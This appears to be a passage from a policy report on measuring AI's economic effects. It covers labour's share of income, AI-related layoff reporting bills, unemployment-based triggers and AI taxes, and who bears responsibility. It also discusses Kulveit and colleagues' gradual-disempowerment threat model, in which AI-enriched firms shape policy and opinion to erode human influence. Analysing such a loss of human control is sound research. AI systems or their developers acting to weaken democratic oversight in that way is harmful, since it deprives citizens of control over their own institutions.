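| State | Complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic processes still influence results | Laws were complex before AI, and governments would be measuring themselves |

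None of these indicators is ready to be a trigger, because Kulveit and colleagues don't say at what level any of them should cause alarm. They treat where such tipping points lie as an open research question.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory as technologically determinist, meaning that it treats technology as the main force and society as something technology acts on. He points out that all the theory's feedback loops make matters worse. In his view, people who lose work or status would organise, and the conflict could slow or redirect the spread of AI. He also thinks the theory neglects how people interpret events. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

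This is a good reason to doubt the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the companies would win. The case for measuring human influence is stronger than the forecast. If people are likely to resist, they need to know what is happening early enough to act, and the same indicators could show whether their resistance was working.

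### Labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines labour's share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation, which includes benefits as well as wages:

Labour's share = workers' pay and benefits ÷ value of output × 100

The bureau's figure covers American businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. Self-employed people's income combines pay for their work with a return on what they own, so the bureau estimates the pay by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector.

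This assumption can change the estimate of labour's share of output. Suppose businesses produce $100 billion of output and pay employees $48 billion for 1.2 billion hours of work, or $40 an hour. Self-employed people work another 150 million hours. Valuing their work at $40 an hour adds $6 billion to labour income, so labour's share is 54%. If they earned $20 an hour, it would be 51%.

The American figures have fallen a long way:

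| Period | Labour's share, businesses outside farming |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1960 (peak) | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The peak figure comes from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and the other figures come from *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). The newest figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

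A broader measure compares employees' pay and benefits with all income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. The two measures are not directly comparable because they cover different parts of the economy and treat self-employed people differently.

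Neither measure shows how much of the fall AI caused. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that labour's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The fall started more than twenty years before companies began to use chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues, who used a different data series, had described labour's share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century.

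The fall in the second quarter of 2026 is also hard to attribute to automation. Labour's share falls when productivity (output per hour) and prices together rise faster than hourly pay:

Growth in labour's share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in prices

At yearly rates, the bureau's first estimates for that quarter give:

2.7% − 1.4% − 7.0% = −5.7%

The labor share fell by about 1.4% over three months, from 53.7% to roughly 53%, mostly because businesses' prices rose much faster than pay. Productivity, which rapid automation should push up, grew more slowly than its average of 2.1% a year since 1947. Hours worked rose slightly.

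AI may still have contributed, because the AI boom can lower labour's share of output even if nobody loses a job. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and workers receive $54 of it. If chip makers with few employees add $4 of output and pay their staff 40 cents of it, labour's share falls from 54% to 52.3%.

To estimate how much AI contributed to the fall, researchers would have to compare industries or occupations that use a lot of AI with similar ones that use little. In its framework for economic policy, Anthropic (2026) cites research of this kind, which found that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations have had weaker employment growth in recent years. This suggests an effect on hiring, but comparing occupations cannot show how much AI has changed the division of national income.

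Revisions would cause a further problem for a trigger. For the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1%, which the bureau later lowered to 53.7%. If a law's duties took effect when the figure fell below 54%, only the revision would have triggered them. A four-quarter average would make this less likely but would delay the response.

### Asking employers about lost jobs

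Employers could instead report how many jobs they cut because of AI. In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, unfilled posts, hiring and retraining to the Department of Labor every quarter. The department would compile a public report.

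The unfilled posts matter because a company can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 80 of its 1,000 employees leave in a year and it replaces only 20, it has 60 fewer jobs and no layoffs.

Employers may not know how many jobs AI has eliminated. An insurer might lose customers, buy claims-processing software and move a call centre abroad in the same year, then cut 300 jobs. It could honestly attribute 50 of those cuts to AI, or 200. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Companies may also overstate AI's role to impress investors, or understate it if they fear a tax.

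A report by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) found that employers cited AI in 54,694 of the more than 1.1 million job cuts announced in 2025, or about 5%. The true share caused by AI could be well above or below that. Foushee and Representative Greg Casar have proposed that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates questions for Congress, study the jobs that AI creates, changes and eliminates.

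Under current law, employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. A draft federal AI law would require them to state in the notice whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* explains. Officials would get this information before the layoffs, but the notices would not cover hiring freezes.

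Warner has also proposed collecting data from the companies that supply AI. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which he introduced with Senator Ted Budd, would let providers and large customers send the Department of Labor figures on how people use AI, broken down by task, region and age. This would avoid guesses about why a job disappeared. But taking part would be voluntary, agencies could not hold a refusal against a company, and the newest data would be three months old. If the three largest of ten providers stayed out, officials could easily mistake customers switching to those three for a fall in AI use.

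### Unemployment as a trigger

Several proposals from 2026 would tie policy to unemployment. Like the countercyclical buffer for banks, these triggers respond to the state of the whole economy, so nobody has to prove which firm caused the problem. Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger in its framework because it is regularly measured and widely understood. The framework has three tiers:

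- At about 5% unemployment, the government would prepare by creating investment accounts for citizens and insuring workers against lower pay in a new job.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and could regulate how fast firms replace workers.
- Above historical peaks, it would replace lost income for longer and might need new taxes, including taxes on AI use.

Anthropic, which sells AI, leaves taxes on AI to the last tier of its framework and does not yet endorse any. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

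The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies immediately. Casar, Foushee and Representative Sara Jacobs introduced it in August to fund jobs in areas such as housing and child care. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, when unemployment is 5% or less, a company pays either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what it earns from AI services and certain deals with related companies, whichever is higher. A company with tokens worth $10 billion and $8 billion in such earnings would owe $240 million, because the tax on its earnings exceeds the $200 million calculated from its tokens. Both rates rise as unemployment goes above 5%.

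The bill uses a measure of unemployment called U-4, which includes people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. In a country with 95 million people in work and 5 million looking, if 2 million workers lose their jobs and give up looking, the ordinary unemployment rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%, because it excludes people who aren't looking. U-4 rises to 7%. It would still exclude people who retire early or return to education.

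Two other plans have less detail. Senator Brian Schatz drafted a bill that would start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York politician then running for Congress, proposed payments to Americans that would begin only if AI displaced workers. Particle.news' *New York Candidate Unveils 'AI Dividend' Tied to Measured Job Loss* lists his possible triggers: a lasting drop in the share of people working or looking for work, lower wages in industries exposed to AI, or rising productivity without job growth. The summary gives no threshold for any of these triggers.

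None of these proposals is law:

| Proposal | Trigger level | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | None (reporting only) | In a Senate committee since November 2025 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | None (voluntary reporting) | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 |
| Foushee and Casar's study of AI and jobs | None | Introduced in the House in 2026 |
| New rules for layoff notices | AI a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff | Part of a draft federal law |
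| Schatz's automatic response | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Draft in March 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tax rates rise when U-4 passes 5% | In two House committees since August 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | About 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks | Company proposal from June 2026 |
| Bores's AI dividend | No figures | Campaign proposal from April 2026 |

A trigger based on unemployment can respond to events unrelated to AI. If an oil shock caused a recession, a tax on AI companies tied to the unemployment rate would rise even though AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. Such a trigger may be acceptable for a jobs programme, since people need work whatever the cause, but it would be harder to justify for rules that slow the use of AI.

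The unemployment rate can also fail to reflect a real change. Crosby notes that it was relatively low in 2026 while labour's share of income was at a record low. People may keep their jobs but lose bargaining power, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about that loss of influence. Anthropic recommends tracking wages and labour's share as well, but does not tie any response to them.

### Providers, employers or the government

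The people most affected by a collective harm often have little power to prevent it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and change their ratings. Across 24 risks, the experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this gap between vulnerability and responsibility weakens the incentive to deal with the risks.

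The experts gave five risks, including inequality and unemployment, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with practical countermeasures. But the definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion, which is less than half a percent of annual US output. The ratings also reflect opinion rather than observed frequencies.

The survey's finding on responsibility is difficult to apply to unemployment. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility partly by whose failure to act would allow the harm to happen. With ten equal providers, most of the harm happens even if one of them acts. Anthropic makes the same point about its own position, arguing that a firm that slows down alone loses its customers to firms that don't.

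#### A levy on all providers

A levy avoids this difficulty because all ten providers pay in proportion to their sales, however small they are. AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar points out, so much of the data exists. Casar's bill covers only large companies, which would leave a gap if many small providers shared the market. When a company uses an open model to cut workforce costs, the bill taxes that company instead of the model's developer.

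The levy may raise far too little to cover the harm. If the ten providers together earn $200 billion a year from AI, a 3% levy raises $6 billion, or $2,000 a year for each of 3 million people who have lost their jobs. Revenue can also fall while job losses rise. If the price of tokens fell by 90% and use doubled, a tax on their value would raise 80% less. The levy also applies at the same rate to a hospital's diagnostic tool and to software that replaces its receptionists.

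#### Employers in one sector

Employers control more of what happens to workers, since they decide whether to dismiss people, retrain them or use AI to produce more with the same staff. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control, which would often make employers responsible for effects on jobs.

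A duty on employers would work best if it covered a whole sector. If AI does the work of junior lawyers, each law firm can save money by training none and later hiring experienced lawyers from its rivals. If every firm does this, there will soon be too few experienced lawyers to hire. Once entry-level hiring had fallen by, for example, 30%, a law could require all firms to train juniors or pay into a training fund. Firms that trained juniors would then no longer be at a disadvantage. The regulator would still have to decide whether AI or a weak market had caused the fall, although a shortage of trainees may justify the duty in either case.

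#### The government

Governments can act without deciding who caused the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that, because no single agent or event causes gradual loss of control, much of the work must be done downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can meet their needs.

The United States has used a trigger of this kind since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the triggers can respond late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. A trigger also achieves little if the government cannot carry out the duty, and many states run the payments on old computer systems that took months to handle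 emergency extensions in the pandemic.

Government support could become harder to fund just when people need it most, because the United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. If national income is $100 billion, with $60 billion going to labour at a tax rate of 30% and $40 billion to capital at 15%, the government collects $24 billion. If labour's share falls to $40 billion and capital's rises to $60 billion, it collects $21 billion.

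Kulveit and colleagues have a deeper objection to relying on the government. If citizens depend on state payments and the state depends on taxes from AI companies, the government has power over citizens' income but no longer needs their work or taxes. A programme that relieves poverty could therefore weaken democratic control. The investment accounts in Anthropic's framework would reduce this danger somewhat, because people would own assets instead of relying on a payment the government could cut. But the accounts take years to grow, so the government would have to start them before unemployment rises.
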